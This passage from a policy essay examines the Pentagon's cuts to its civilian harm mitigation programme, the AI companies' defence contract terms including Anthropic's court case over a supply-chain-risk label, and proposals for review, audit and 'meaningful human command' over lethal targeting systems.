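The Pentagon had begun to build some of these checks. In 2022, after press reports of botched airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria, it published a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. According to Just Security, the plan set out more than 100 actions over four years. It put staff at the military's major commands to assess civilian harm and study where civilians were, and it created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. ProPublica reports that the idea was to put specialists in preventing civilian harm on the targeting teams. Congress also wrote the centre into law, according to CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war.

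The Pentagon was still setting up its civilian protection programme when Pete Hegseth became defense secretary in January 2025. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that he asked the top commanders whether to cut the programme, and all of them said he should keep it intact. He gutted it anyway, and the centre went from 40 staff that January to nine by the end of the year. According to a report shared with The Intercept, the Pentagon also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Without records of past mistakes, nobody can calculate how often a signature or a piece of software is wrong.

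Whether the cuts led to more civilian deaths is harder to establish. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026) argue in *From Promise to Peril* that they contributed to more civilian casualties, citing US strikes on a migrant detention centre in Yemen and on a school in Minab, Iran, where more than 150 people died, including 120 children. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials say the policies would almost certainly have reduced the harm. They may well be right, since the plan called for mapping where civilians were in real time. But US fighting in Yemen and Iran would have raised the death toll even without the cuts.

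Rose and Allam report that by August 2026 the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration. Its inspector general had meanwhile examined how the department carried out the plan. Under the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026), a recommendation stays open until the office verifies that officials acted on it. That would be a good rule for the audits too, but it depends on inspectors who can't easily be removed. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told Allam that the administration had fired inspectors general and lowered the level of approval needed for lethal force.

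### What the AI companies' contracts allow

Some limits on lethal AI have come from the companies that sell it. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025.

Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a court opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused in February, and in March Hegseth declared the use of Claude a supply chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion 2–1 on 25 September. The judges were applying a procurement law, so they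 did not decide how much human control a weapon needs. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought in November that the court probably would.

OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon in February and published part of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not to independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, the clause adds little to what the Pentagon already forbids.

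OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the models. They run only in the cloud, not on weapons, OpenAI staff with security clearance stay involved, and the company runs its own checks for prohibited uses. The cloud-only limit would make it hard to use the models in a drone that has to work without a radio link. It would do much less to prevent another system like Lavender, because software can draw up a target list in a data centre long before an aircraft takes off.

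OpenAI also says that the contract holds the Pentagon to today's rules even if they change. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, compared the published wording with American contract law and concluded that OpenAI appears to be wrong. The wording gives OpenAI some support because it cites the directive by its 2023 date, but that citation appears only in a sentence about testing.

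Google's deal, signed in April 2026, permits "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web. It also states that the system should not be used for autonomous weapons "(including target selection) without appropriate human oversight and control". The words about target selection might cover decision-support systems, but they do not specify what oversight is appropriate. eWeek reports that Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

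None of these published clauses sets a review time, requires independent evidence or holds anyone accountable for a threshold. A company can refuse to sell, but Anthropic's case shows that refusing may harm the company, and the Pentagon had other suppliers.

### Speed, accuracy and secrecy

The requirements are meant for attacks on people, especially those an army plans in advance. A strike on a man asleep at home, for example, leaves time for review. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so ten minutes of review would get them killed. The crew doesn't need that review, because the target is not a person who might turn out to be a civilian.

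Soldiers under fire would need an exception, and commanders would be tempted to overuse it. The Uruzgan strike was supposedly self-defence, although the drone crew had watched the convoy for more than four hours. An army could record how long it watched before each strike and audit every use of the exception that followed more than a few minutes of watching.

People may also make more mistakes than machines, in which case adding a reviewer could make a good list worse. An army could check this by giving the same test files to reviewers alone, to the software alone and to both together. If the software did best alone, the army should redesign the review or drop it, and put the effort into independent evidence and audits, but someone would still have to be accountable for the threshold.

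Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. The Intercept had to sue for the AI contracts and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. One document included a request for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told The Intercept that this was a draft and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove the language. But The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. If outsiders can't find out what a contract says, they have little chance of learning how an officer reviewed a target.

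Still, much of what a stronger standard would measure isn't sensitive. An enemy would learn little from reading that reviewers caught 62 of 100 false files, or that investigators had identified 40% of the dead. Governments could publish such figures without naming a target or describing a signature. Someone with access to the files but outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general or a legislative committee, would have to confirm them. Congress could require this in the annual defence bill, to which outside groups hope to add safeguards on military AI, according to Axios.

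Other countries couldn't verify the figures, because a satellite that can photograph a missile silo can't show how long an officer looked at a file. A treaty on target review would depend mainly on governments reporting honestly about themselves, and journalists and survivors could check only who died.

### Does control belong with the commander?

Hepworth and colleagues would replace meaningful human control with meaningful human *command*. They define control as direct oversight by a person who can intervene and has enough time to understand the information and act on it. In battle, they argue, an enemy can jam the communications link this requires, and waiting for a person gives up the speed that makes autonomous systems useful. Armies already use mission command to manage subordinates they can't watch. The commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and remains responsible,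 while the subordinate decides how to carry out the task.

Their example is a fictional robot vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report back if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander learns of the detour during the journey and approves it.

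Much of the control over an attack comes before anyone fires. An official who approves a loose signature may do more harm than any one drone crew. That is a reason to make a named person answer for the threshold. Hepworth and colleagues also want accountability throughout a system's life.

But signature strikes were already rather like mission command. Senior officials approved a kind of target, and people further down decided who fitted it. This failed partly because the officials had no reliable way to learn that their description picked out the wrong people. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of responsibility always exists. One existed in Kabul, but the military held nobody accountable. Giving commanders more responsibility before launch makes audits after the strike more important, since the commander may never see the people the weapon attacks.

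Losing contact also has different consequences in the evacuation than in an attack. The commander could approve the detour late because the soldier was still alive, but approving a mistaken killing afterwards is no use. The vehicle had to keep moving when it lost contact, while a weapon sent to attack people could usually hold its fire.
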